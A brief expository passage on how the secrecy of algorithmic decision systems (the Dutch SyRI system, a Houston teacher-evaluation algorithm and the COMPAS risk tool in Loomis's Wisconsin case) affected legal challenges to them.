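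Secrecy sometimes helped people who challenged a system. SyRI's opponents and Houston's teachers could argue that they had no way to check the results, without having to show that any result was wrong. Loomis made much the same argument in Wisconsin and lost, and judges there can still consult COMPAS.
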